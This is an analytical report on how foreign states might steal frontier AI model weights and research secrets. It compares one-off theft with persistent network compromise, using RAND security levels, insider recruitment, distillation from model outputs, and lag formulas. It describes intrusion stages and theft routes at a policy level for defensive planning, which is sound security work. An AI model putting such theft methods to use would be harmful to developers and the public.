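# One-off model theft versus persistent compromise of an AI developer's networks

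## One theft and continuing access: what the terms mean

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Each new model requires a great deal of computing power, data and research. A foreign state can try to steal that capability to get it sooner than it could by building its own models. What it gains depends largely on whether it steals once or can keep stealing.

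Suppose a rival copies a developer's finished model and then loses its access. At that point, the rival has roughly the same capability as the developer. The developer keeps building better models, so the rival falls further behind unless it can improve its copy at the same pace. A rival that keeps its access can also copy later models, and each new copy narrows the gap. The lag measures this gap as the number of months since the developer reached the rival's current capability.

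### What a developer holds, and where

The obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. They are stored as a file on the developer's servers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND that supplies much of the vocabulary of this subject, puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes, or thousands of gigabytes. The report gives training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief with the file avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

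A model's weights are rarely kept in only one place. RAND lists five settings where a developer has to protect them: training, research on trained models, internal company use, the online service for customers, and installations that another organisation runs on its own machines. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout a training run, so the half-trained successor to today's model already exists as files that an intruder could copy.

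Training code, the software that turns data and chips into a model, is stored in shared repositories and on researchers' own computers. Algorithmic insights are harder to locate. They are the techniques and know-how for building better models, such as a way of cleaning data or a cheaper way of running the finished system. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to the report on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) trace them to code, documents, chat messages, slides for executives and people's heads. Someone could learn some of the most valuable ones by overhearing a phone call.

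Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a fictional scenario of a US–Chinese race to build superhuman AI, compared the theft of one kilobyte of important secrets a month with the theft of a two-terabyte model. The model is about two billion times larger than a month's secrets (Dean's text has "around a million", apparently a slip). Dean also estimated that around 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. A company can't guard what employees remember the way it can guard a two-terabyte file.

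An intruder can also find the developer's plans in email, shared documents and presentations, including research roadmaps, experimental results, chip orders and launch dates. These add little capability by themselves, but an intruder who reads them learns when the next model will be ready and who is working on it.

### The stages of a state intrusion

State hackers tend to work through a target in a regular order. *Targeted attack life cycle*, by the security firm Mandiant, divides an intrusion into eight stages, which this report groups into four. The intruder first gains entry, usually after studying the target, by deceiving an employee or exploiting a flaw in a system that faces the internet. It then secures a lasting foothold, often with several separate ways back in. During collection, it widens its access, finds the valuable material and gathers it. The last stage is exfiltration, moving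 the stolen data out of the victim's network.

Most targeted attackers keep their access after completing a mission in case someone assigns them another, according to *Cyber Attack Lifecycle*, a guide from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) Cyber Center. A thief who wanted only one thing could leave after taking it.

The defender has two further stages, detection and eviction. Detection is the moment the victim notices the intruder, and dwell time is the time between the intruder's entry and detection. Eviction means removing the intruder and every means of return, which is hard when the intruder has prepared several. Even then, the intruder may come back. In 2012 conference slides on this kind of clean-up, Mandiant's Jim Aldridge advised clients to "redefine winning", since such attackers will return, and to try to find them faster the next time.

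RAND's 2024 report states that most intruders of this class persist for years before discovery. For this it cites a study of how long unknown software flaws survive, rather than how long intruders go undetected, so the statement is weak evidence on its own. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, so any estimate based on published cases leaves out most of the evidence.

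### The two scenarios and the cases between them

In a one-off theft, the thief copies a model or a set of secrets once and has no access afterward. The thief may spend a year preparing and months inside the network beforehand, but the theft still counts as one-off if access ends with it. Access might end because the developer notices the intrusion or replaces the system the thief was using, or because an employee who was helping the thief leaves.

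Persistent compromise is continuing covert access to a developer's systems or staff that lets a rival take new material as it appears. The nearest official concept is the *advanced persistent threat*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a skilled and well-funded adversary that typically tries to extend its presence in an organisation's systems to keep extracting information or to do damage. It pursues its aims "repeatedly over an extended period of time" and adapts as the defender resists. The term describes a type of attacker rather than a situation, so it also covers an adversary that tries for lasting access but gets only one model.

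Access also has to reach the right material. An intruder who has read a company's email for three years has persistent access to its plans and many of its insights, but may never have reached the servers that hold the weights. So a developer can face persistent compromise of one asset and, at worst, one-off theft of another.

Some cases fall between the two definitions. For example, a rival might break in, lose access, and break in again. Whether this resembles one theft or continuing access depends on how soon it gets back in. If the developer finishes a new model every four months and the rival breaks in once a year, the rival misses two models out of three, and its lag grows between break-ins as it would after a single theft.

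An insider, meaning an employee or contractor who passes material to the rival, can fit either definition. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which the rival gets its own agent hired. An engineer who copies files in the last week of a job commits a one-off theft, and what the engineer remembers goes out of date much as a stolen model does. An engineer who stays and keeps reporting to the rival is a persistent compromise, possibly with no malicious software for the security team to find.

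Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires no break-in, because ordinary customer access is enough. In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That finding also covers training data that American firms help to supply, so it doesn't measure distillation alone. Developers may be able to stop direct harvesting fairly simply, but Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, described the purchase of other people's conversations with a model as much harder to catch. As with persistent compromise, a rival can repeat distillation with every new product, but it yields only an imitation and can't reach a model that the developer has not yet let customers use.

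### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which is the protection needed to stop attacks at the capacity with the same number. The resources in the table are rough upper limits.

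| Capacity | Typical attackers | Staff | Duration | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | 10 | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
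| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber institutions |
| OC5 | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations |

The last two rows, OC4 and OC5, cover states, and RAND's claims about protection are weaker there. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but RAND calls the equivalent claim for SL5 only plausible. RAND also estimates that the top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a developer that stops most of them may still be breached by a state that keeps trying. Insiders remain a threat even after a developer reaches SL3, because each capacity includes the abilities of those below it, and an intelligence service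 can recruit an insider and support that person with all its other resources.

RAND sets benchmark security measures for each level. SL1 is ordinary corporate security, with multifactor login and commercial security products. At SL2 the developer keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them and brings in outside testers, but RAND assumes at this level that no employee is hostile. At SL3 the developer also guards against hostile employees by giving fewer people access, having them work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and running a programme to detect insider threats. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. Security professionals whom Dean polled at workshops broadly agreed that a company would probably need government help to reach SL5.

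Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 at the end of 2024 and thought Google might be at SL3. These are an outside forecaster's estimates. They are two years old and not backed by an audit.

The levels fit one-off theft better than persistent compromise. RAND asks whether an operation of a given size would get the weights, and has no separate scale for how long an intruder could stay or how many models it could take. Under Dean's stricter version, the developer must have a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights within two months. A company could meet that standard and still lose its weights to an intruder who had two years.

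### Two opposite assumptions, and what a judgement needs

Views differ widely on what is already happening or soon will. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen assumed from the laboratories' lax security that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. He wrote this during an online quarrel with a fellow investor (Hetzner 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*). Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* quotes the post. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Dean's forecast accompanies, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of one frontier model once, in February 2027. Its planners had expected the developer to notice and close the way in.

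The two are closer than they look. Andreessen was writing about research and code, and the single theft in *AI 2027* is of weights. In that scenario too, Chinese spies have been supplying algorithmic secrets for years before the theft. The sharper disagreement is over whether a rival could copy the weights of model after model, and a judgement on that for any particular developer needs four quantities:

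- Absorption delay, the time between a model's completion at the developer and the rival's having its stolen copy in use. It covers getting the file out and setting the model up on the rival's own chips.
- Release interval, the time between one new frontier model and the next inside the developer, whether or not the company sells either of them.
- Duration of access, from the rival's entry until its last way in closes. This can exceed the dwell time, because eviction takes a while after detection, or fall short of it, if a routine change of systems shuts the intruder out before anyone has noticed.
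- Cost of copying, which includes money and staff but also the risk that the transfer itself gives the intruder away. The money may matter less than the table suggests: RAND points out that a state which already has the tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more operation than it would to build them from nothing.

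## What a stolen model gives a rival and what research secrets add

A thief who takes a model's weights avoids the cost of training that model but still has to pay to train the next one, and the weights give little guidance on how to build it. Persistent access to the developer's networks can also reveal how to build models, so it gives a rival a different kind of advantage as well as a larger one.

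### What weights alone yield

A rival with enough suitable chips can run a stolen checkpoint immediately. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for a particular use. Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, lists what a thief could gain. A state could train away the model's safeguards and then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. It could sell the weights to other states, perhaps for more than $100 million, though Banerjee doubts they would be worth much if freely available models were only a couple of months behind. It could also obtain a model the developer had not yet released.

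Banerjee expected little profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. He also expected the thief to learn little about AI research, because the weights show little beyond the model's architecture, meaning how the parts of the network are arranged and connected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. But a thief can't learn from them how the developer cleaned its data or which experiments failed.

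A thief might be able to learn research secrets by questioning the stolen model, if the developer had trained it on internal documents. A reader of Banerjee's post doubted that current models were trained on such documents. A developer can check this, since it knows what went into its training data.

A rival can also use a stolen model to train its own models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, warned that Chinese developers could distil stolen models into smaller and cheaper ones. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. About four billion tokens of output were enough to distil one leading Chinese model. A rival that has the weights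 can generate that much on its own machines, without needing an account that the developer could block. However, distillation mainly helps the rival catch up with the stolen model and does little to help it go beyond that model.

### Three kinds of insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights by the stage at which a developer uses them:

- Pretraining and training-time insights change how a developer builds the basic model. They include new architectures, better ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more compute and data.
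- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. Fine-tuning methods belong here.
- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it. Examples are storing the weights at lower numerical precision and prompting the model to reason step by step.

A research insight confers what has been called a "generative advantage": its owner can apply it to several generations of models and adapt it to its own equipment. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model then trains by trial and error to produce answers that score well. A rival that learned the method before publication would have had no new model to run, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much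 more useful.

The same report gives six properties for judging an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how it might leak, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. The last column of the table applies them to this example.

| Property | Question | Human feedback method, before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much would a thief have to copy or remember? | Little; a few sentences convey the core idea |
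| Access | How many staff need it for their work? | At first a small research team, later everyone who helps to train models with it |
| Medium | Where does it exist? | Code, internal documents and researchers' memories |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | Hardly, until customers can use a model trained this way |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models? | Yes, on almost any large language model |
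| Shelf life | How soon will something better replace it, or someone else discover it? | The secret ended with publication in 2017, but the method stayed useful for years |

The example also shows how hard it is to tell which secrets will matter. When researchers published the method in 2017, they demonstrated it on video games and simulated robots, and today's kind of large language model did not yet exist. A spy who had stolen it a year earlier would have had to recognize its importance well before most of the field did. A rival with lasting access doesn't have to guess, because it can wait to see which techniques the developer adopts.

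Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their framework on a literature review and the judgements of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten contributed separately, and the team interviewed eight individually. Nearly all of them worked in security, and the list of participants includes only one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety. The experts rated how feasible various methods of theft were and how well defences would work. They did not rate the value of particular insights, and the report does not try to quantify it. Its findings on how secrets leak are therefore better supported than its account of what those secrets are worth.

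### What a secret is worth without the chips to match

Other researchers have measured the value of better techniques, usually by how much extra compute a developer would need to do as well without them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of insights would be worth an eightfold increase in compute. A single insight can account for much of that. The paper credits the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with nearly two years' worth of the field's algorithmic progress.

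The savings behind these averages depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known improvements. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older design it replaced to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder target that took more compute. Most of the other improvements they tested gave less than a twofold saving each, whatever the scale. When they extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain. They extrapolated a long way, since their largest model had 29 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). If the extrapolation holds, the same stolen technique is worth more to a rival with large data centres than to one without.

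Compute seems to matter more than private techniques at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on a broad exam-style test. Compute explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. Company know-how made a bigger difference among smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. A rival short of chips might therefore use stolen secrets to build good, cheap models but still be unable to match the best ones.

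The usual counterexample is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it to illustrate how insights can offset a shortage of hardware. But DeepSeek still had substantial hardware. Analysts cited in the same report put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covers only the final training run of one model, not earlier research and experiments.

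Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a company that understood another developer's new technique on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Companies that follow the leaders also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, because they have to find out for themselves what works. But Epoch AI was considering copying through gossip, hiring and public information. A rival inside the developer's network could read about a technique before the model came out and see the results of experiments, including the failures. This would save some time and experimental compute, so persistent compromise is probably more useful to a rival than those kinds of copying.

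### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting secrets first

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that research secrets needed protection against states years before weights did. He expected GPT-4's weights to be out of date soon and to do little for China without the recipe. But developers were already working out the techniques for much more powerful systems, and he argued that a technique stolen in 2024 would still be useful when a rival built one. He singled out reinforcement learning and artificially generated training data, which he expected developers to need once they ran short of human-written text. He thought such secrets could help a rival as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He predicted that without much better security, American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

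Aschenbrenner's claim was soon tested. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that the technique's benefit on some mathematics and science tests was equivalent to using roughly ten times the compute. The estimate is loose, with results ranging from no gain to a hundredfold one, and it partly reflects the longer time these models spend on each answer. Still, Aschenbrenner had identified the right technique, and his estimate of its value was plausible.

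The secret lasted only about four months after o1's release. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 could match o1 on many tasks, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called it a true replication. DeepSeek also published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes four stages of training: training on a few thousand worked examples, reinforcement learning, further training on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and a second round of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

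It is less certain whether DeepSeek found the method independently. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web. One outside expert could not rule out copying, but thought other laboratories' replication attempts supported DeepSeek's account. None of these accounts offers evidence that DeepSeek stole OpenAI's research. Several other companies also produced reasoning models within months, which suggests theft wasn't necessary.

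Observability helps explain the speed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer the concept of reasoning models. Once o1 was on sale, everyone knew the approach worked and could put effort into reproducing it. Epoch AI gives a similar case from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Tighter security at OpenAI might have kept the details of o1 from a spy, but OpenAI could have hidden the idea only by keeping the model off the market.

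This test is biased because outsiders can study only the secrets that got out, and not, for example, techniques that a developer has kept to itself for three years. Developers evidently believe they still have secrets worth keeping. When the evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

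Aschenbrenner's argument for guarding secrets early still holds for techniques that leave no trace in the product, but stealing a technique that customers can recognise may gain a rival only a few months. A single theft of such secrets soon loses its value, so a rival that wants to stay close to the developer has to keep collecting new ones.

### The exception: models that do AI research

The case for ranking weights below research secrets assumed that a stolen model goes out of date without changing how fast the thief can work. Aschenbrenner saw that this would stop being true. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, because China could use it to speed up its own research even from far behind. The improvements would outlast the stolen model, and each better model could help build the next.

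Models already provide some of this help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarised METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. The study found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

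As a rough estimate, if the pace of research doubles and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone makes research about 1.8 times as fast. A rival that got the same benefit from a stolen model would do a year's research in under seven months. Banerjee imagined a future model that speeds up research fivefold, which would cut that time to less than two and a half months.

A real rival would probably gain less. It already has its own AI assistants, so the theft adds only the stolen model's advantage over them. It also needs chips to run many copies of the model, and more chips to run the experiments they propose. Epoch AI expects AI-assisted research to widen the gap between companies with plenty of compute and those without, even if the gap in compute stays the same. Meanwhile, the developer still has the stolen model and will soon have a better one. At the speed-ups METR measured, one theft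 would give the rival a lasting benefit but might not let it catch up with the developer.

How much the rival gains also depends on when it steals the model. Once a model is on sale, a rival may be able to use it for research as a customer, within the developer's limits. Before release, theft may be the only way to get it. Banerjee saw the most value in stealing unreleased models that speed up research, and The Cipher Brief also called models built for AI research and development especially attractive targets. Dean expected a lead in research speed to compound, and therefore expected American companies to start tightening their security in 2026. If a developer uses such a model internally for months before release, it can't assume that its next model will make up for the theft of that one checkpoint.

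## Calculating how far behind a rival stays

A rival that steals nothing still makes progress by training its own models and learning from published research and products on sale. Its normal lag is the number of months it trails the developer without theft. A stolen model helps only while it is better than what the rival would otherwise have had. The benefit of a theft is therefore the number of months it cuts from the normal lag, for as long as that reduction lasts.

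A worked example needs only three numbers: a normal lag of 7 months, an absorption delay of 2 months and a release interval of 3 months. All three are illustrative, and only the normal lag comes from a published average. An analyst studying a particular developer should replace them.

### Where the numbers come from

The estimate of the normal lag comes from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. American models have held the top score since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

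Newer figures suggest a shorter lag. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. That comparison is not between countries, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi-K3, came out in July 2026. On the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, as scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

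However, the same open-weight models were eight points behind on the index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gain takes about seven months. The two measures can differ when leading models improve in jumps, because a follower may then be many points behind a model that is only a few months old. Seven months is a reasonable starting value, but four is worth testing too.

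The measured lag of seven months may already reflect copying. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that Chinese companies have stayed close partly through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls on chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument. But if the argument is right, or if some rival already has hidden access to a developer's network, the lag would be longer without copying.

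Developers also finish models they don't put on sale. An appendix to METR's study of Anthropic lists three that finished training in 2026: one in July, one in August or September and one in September or October. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), the last scored 178.6 on Anthropic's version of the index, while Claude Opus 5.5, which was on sale, scored 174.5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz equated 1.5 points on that scale with about a month of progress. By that conversion, the unreleased model was nearly three months ahead of Opus 5.5.

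These dates also suggest that Anthropic finishes a model every month or two, but some are small steps. Its August risk report described one internal model as only "somewhat more capable" than its predecessor. Three months is therefore a cautious guess at the release interval, meaning the time between models worth stealing. The two-month absorption delay is only an assumption.

### One copy that never improves

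Suppose the rival steals a model on the day the developer finishes it and has it running two months later. The rival is now 2 months behind instead of 7. If it can't improve the copy, the lag grows by one month every month. After *t* months of use it is

L = 2 + t

until L reaches 7. That takes five months. By then the rival's own models are as good as the stolen one, and the theft no longer helps.

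We can compare this case with others by multiplying the reduction in the rival's lag, in months, by the number of months the reduction lasts. A rival that is two months closer than normal for six months has avoided 12 "lag-months". Here the reduction starts at five months and shrinks steadily to zero over five months. It averages 2.5 months, so the total is 2.5 × 5 = 12.5 lag-months.

This assumes lucky timing. A thief who breaks in at a random moment finds a model that is a month and a half old on average. The lag then starts at 3.5 months, and the total falls to about 6.

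### One copy and a rival that keeps learning

A real rival would improve a stolen model, using its own work and whatever it learned from the developer's later products. Economists have a standard way to describe this kind of catching up. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps (1966) modelled a country that adopts technology already known elsewhere. The further behind the country is, the more there is to adopt and the faster it improves. Education speeds up adoption.

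The same idea works for AI if the developer's progress is counted in months, so that it advances by one month every month. For each month it is behind, the rival makes up a fraction *k* of a month. The lag therefore changes at the rate

dL/dt = 1 − kL

The lag stops changing when *kL* equals 1, so the normal lag is 1/*k*. With a normal lag of 7 months, *k* is 1/7, or about 0.14 per month.

Just after the theft the rival is only 2 months behind, so there is little left for it to learn from the developer. It advances at two-sevenths of the developer's pace and starts to slip back. As the lag grows it learns faster and slips more slowly. Solving the equation gives

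L = 7 − 5e^(−t/7)

The rival's lag is 4.9 months after half a year and 6.1 months after a year. The initial advantage halves about every five months. Over 24 months the rival avoids about 34 lag-months, nearly three times as many as with a frozen copy. A longer period adds almost nothing, because the total can never exceed 35.

The weak assumption is that the rival progresses only by following the developer. A rival with a strong research programme would make some advances even if it were level with the developer. If it can manage half the developer's pace unaided and its normal lag is still 7 months, *k* is only 1/14, the advantage takes twice as long to fade, and the theft is worth about 57 lag-months over two years. A rival that could match the developer's pace from any starting point would keep the whole five-month gain permanently. That is unlikely for a rival that has only the weights,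 but more plausible for one that has also stolen the research behind them.

### Copying every new model

With continuing access, the rival gets a new copy each time the developer finishes a model. Each copy comes into use two months after the developer completes it, so the lag drops to 2. It then grows for three months, until the next copy arrives, and reaches 5 just before it drops again. The average is 3.5 months:

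average lag = absorption delay + half the release interval = 2 + 1.5

The absorption delay keeps the lag from reaching zero. Even if the developer finished a new model every day, the rival would still be two months behind.

The rival is on average 3.5 months closer than normal throughout, so over 24 months it avoids 3.5 × 24 = 84 lag-months.

| Scenario | Lag after 6 months | Lag after 12 months | Lag-months avoided in 24 months |
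|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, never improved | 7 | 7 | 12.5 |
| One copy, rival keeps learning | 4.9 | 6.1 | about 34 |
| Every new model copied | moves between 2 and 5 | moves between 2 and 5 | 84 |

The figure of 84 assumes that the rival leaves each copy unchanged until the next one arrives, so the fairest comparison is with the 12.5 for one theft, which makes continuing access worth about seven times as much. A rival that also improves each copy would have an average lag of 2.9 months and avoid about 98 lag-months, about three times the 34 for one theft. For the rival that can manage half the developer's pace unaided, the totals are 108 and 57, a ratio of just under two.

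With other inputs, these formulas give the totals. N is the normal lag, *a* the absorption delay, *r* the release interval and T the period in months:

- One copy, never improved: (N − a)² / 2
- One copy, rival keeps learning: N × (N − a), less a small amount for the part that falls after the period ends
- Every new model copied: (N − a − r/2) × T

The first formula holds if the advantage runs out within the period. The last formula holds if *a* + *r* is no more than N. If the sum is greater than N, the rival's own models overtake each copy before the next one arrives.

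### A shock that fades and a level that moves

A single theft reduces the rival's lag only temporarily. The rival still has the same chips and researchers, and it can see no more of the developer's work from outside than before, so its lag gradually returns to 7 months. Timing the theft better or installing the stolen model faster makes the initial drop larger but doesn't prevent this return.

Continuing access lowers the level to which the lag returns. In the example, the lag moves around 3.5 months while access lasts, instead of settling at 7. The total benefit therefore grows by 42 lag-months a year, while the total benefit of a single theft is limited. When access ends, the last stolen copy has the same effect as a one-off theft, and the lag gradually rises again.

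In Nelson and Phelps's equations, more education brings a country permanently closer to the best available technology, but in the long run the country grows only as fast as that technology improves. An intruder who copies everything likewise stays close behind the developer and can't overtake it by copying.

A steady supply of research secrets raises *k* by letting the rival learn faster, whereas stolen weights reduce the lag at once. If reading the developer's documents raised *k* from 1/7 to 1/5, the normal lag would fall to 5 months. The rival would get there gradually and avoid about 38 lag-months over two years, slightly more than it would gain by stealing one model and learning from there. The intruder would never have touched a server that held weights. The increase in *k* is hypothetical, but the example shows why a developer with well-guarded weights can still lose much of its lead.

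Repeated break-ins fall between one-off theft and persistent compromise. A rival that steals one new model each year avoids 25 lag-months in two years if it can't improve the model, and about 57 with learning. Expelling an intruder who gets back in a year later therefore prevents a good part of the loss, though far from all of it.

The number of models copied matters more than the length of access. If the copies are frozen, the first saves the rival 12.5 lag-months and each further copy saves another 10.5. An intruder who stays for a year but gets only one chance to copy a model gains no more than a thief who leaves the next day, unless the intruder also collects research. Even a rival that gets only every second model avoids 50 lag-months in two years.

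### Changing the inputs

The table shows how the totals change when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | One copy, never improved | One copy, rival keeps learning | Every new model copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 12.5 | 34 | 84 |
| Normal lag 4 months | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Normal lag 10 months | 32 | 73 | 156 |
| Normal lag 18 months | 128 | 212 | 348 |
| Absorption delay 4 months | 4.5 | 20 | 36 |
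| Release interval 1.5 months | 12.5 | 34 | 102 |
| Compute for a quarter of the intended use | 3 | 8 | 21 |

**Normal lag.** This input matters most. If Chinese developers are only four months behind, one theft is worth very little, and even continuing access gains them less than a month on average. The figure to use is roughly ten months if an intruder can reach unreleased models that are three months ahead of those on sale, provided the rival doesn't hold back its own models for as long. Eighteen months is the midpoint of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure with tighter controls on chips and distillation. A lead that size would make one frozen copy worth ten times as much as in the base case. Policies that slow a rival's own progress also give it more reason to steal, so a government that tightens chip controls should expect more attempts to break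 into its developers' networks.

A rival might take months to put a stolen model to use, because it has to move a very large file without attracting attention or adapt the model to different chips. With a delay of four months, continuous copying loses more than half its value and a single frozen copy loses almost two-thirds. At seven months, neither is worth anything, because each copy is out of date before the rival can use it. Anthropic's paper predicts that a government with a model capable of some new military task could field it within weeks. That prediction concerns a model the government already controls, and a stolen one would probably take longer.

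If the developer finishes a significant new internal model every six weeks, a rival that copies them all is 2.75 months behind on average. The gain from a single theft doesn't change, so more frequent models widen the difference between the two scenarios. The rival must also copy twice as many files, which gives the developer twice as many chances to notice.

The last row of the table assumes that a rival has only enough compute to meet a quarter of its intended use with the stolen model and does the rest with its own model. This is a crude adjustment, because some uses need far more compute than others. A few copies might be enough to find flaws in an enemy's software, but running thousands of automated researchers would take a large data centre. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026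 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies can also use foreign chips, so their shortage is smaller than those figures imply. If new models need more compute than old ones, the shortage will hurt a persistent intruder more than a one-off thief, because each new model it steals will be harder to run than the last.

### A frontier that speeds up

The calculation so far assumes that the developer advances at a steady pace. METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed gives reason to doubt that. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3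 or as high as 3.

METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and it offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

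Epoch AI's outside benchmarking, however, had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026, according to a report on automated AI research by the US think tank IFP. This may be because most of the acceleration is out of public view. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by normal progress, and that only Anthropic's internal models rule this out. An intruder inside the network could reach those internal models, so METR's figure is more relevant than one based on products for estimating the value of access.

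The effect of a faster frontier on the lag depends on whether the rival speeds up too, and in the catch-up equation it does. If the developer doubles its pace, the capability gap settles at twice its old size, because the rival learns twice as fast from a leader that is twice as far ahead. The developer covers this larger gap at twice the speed, so the lag is still 7 months. The totals of 12.5, 34 and 84 don't change either. But each month of lag now represents twice as much progress, so each month avoided is worth more.

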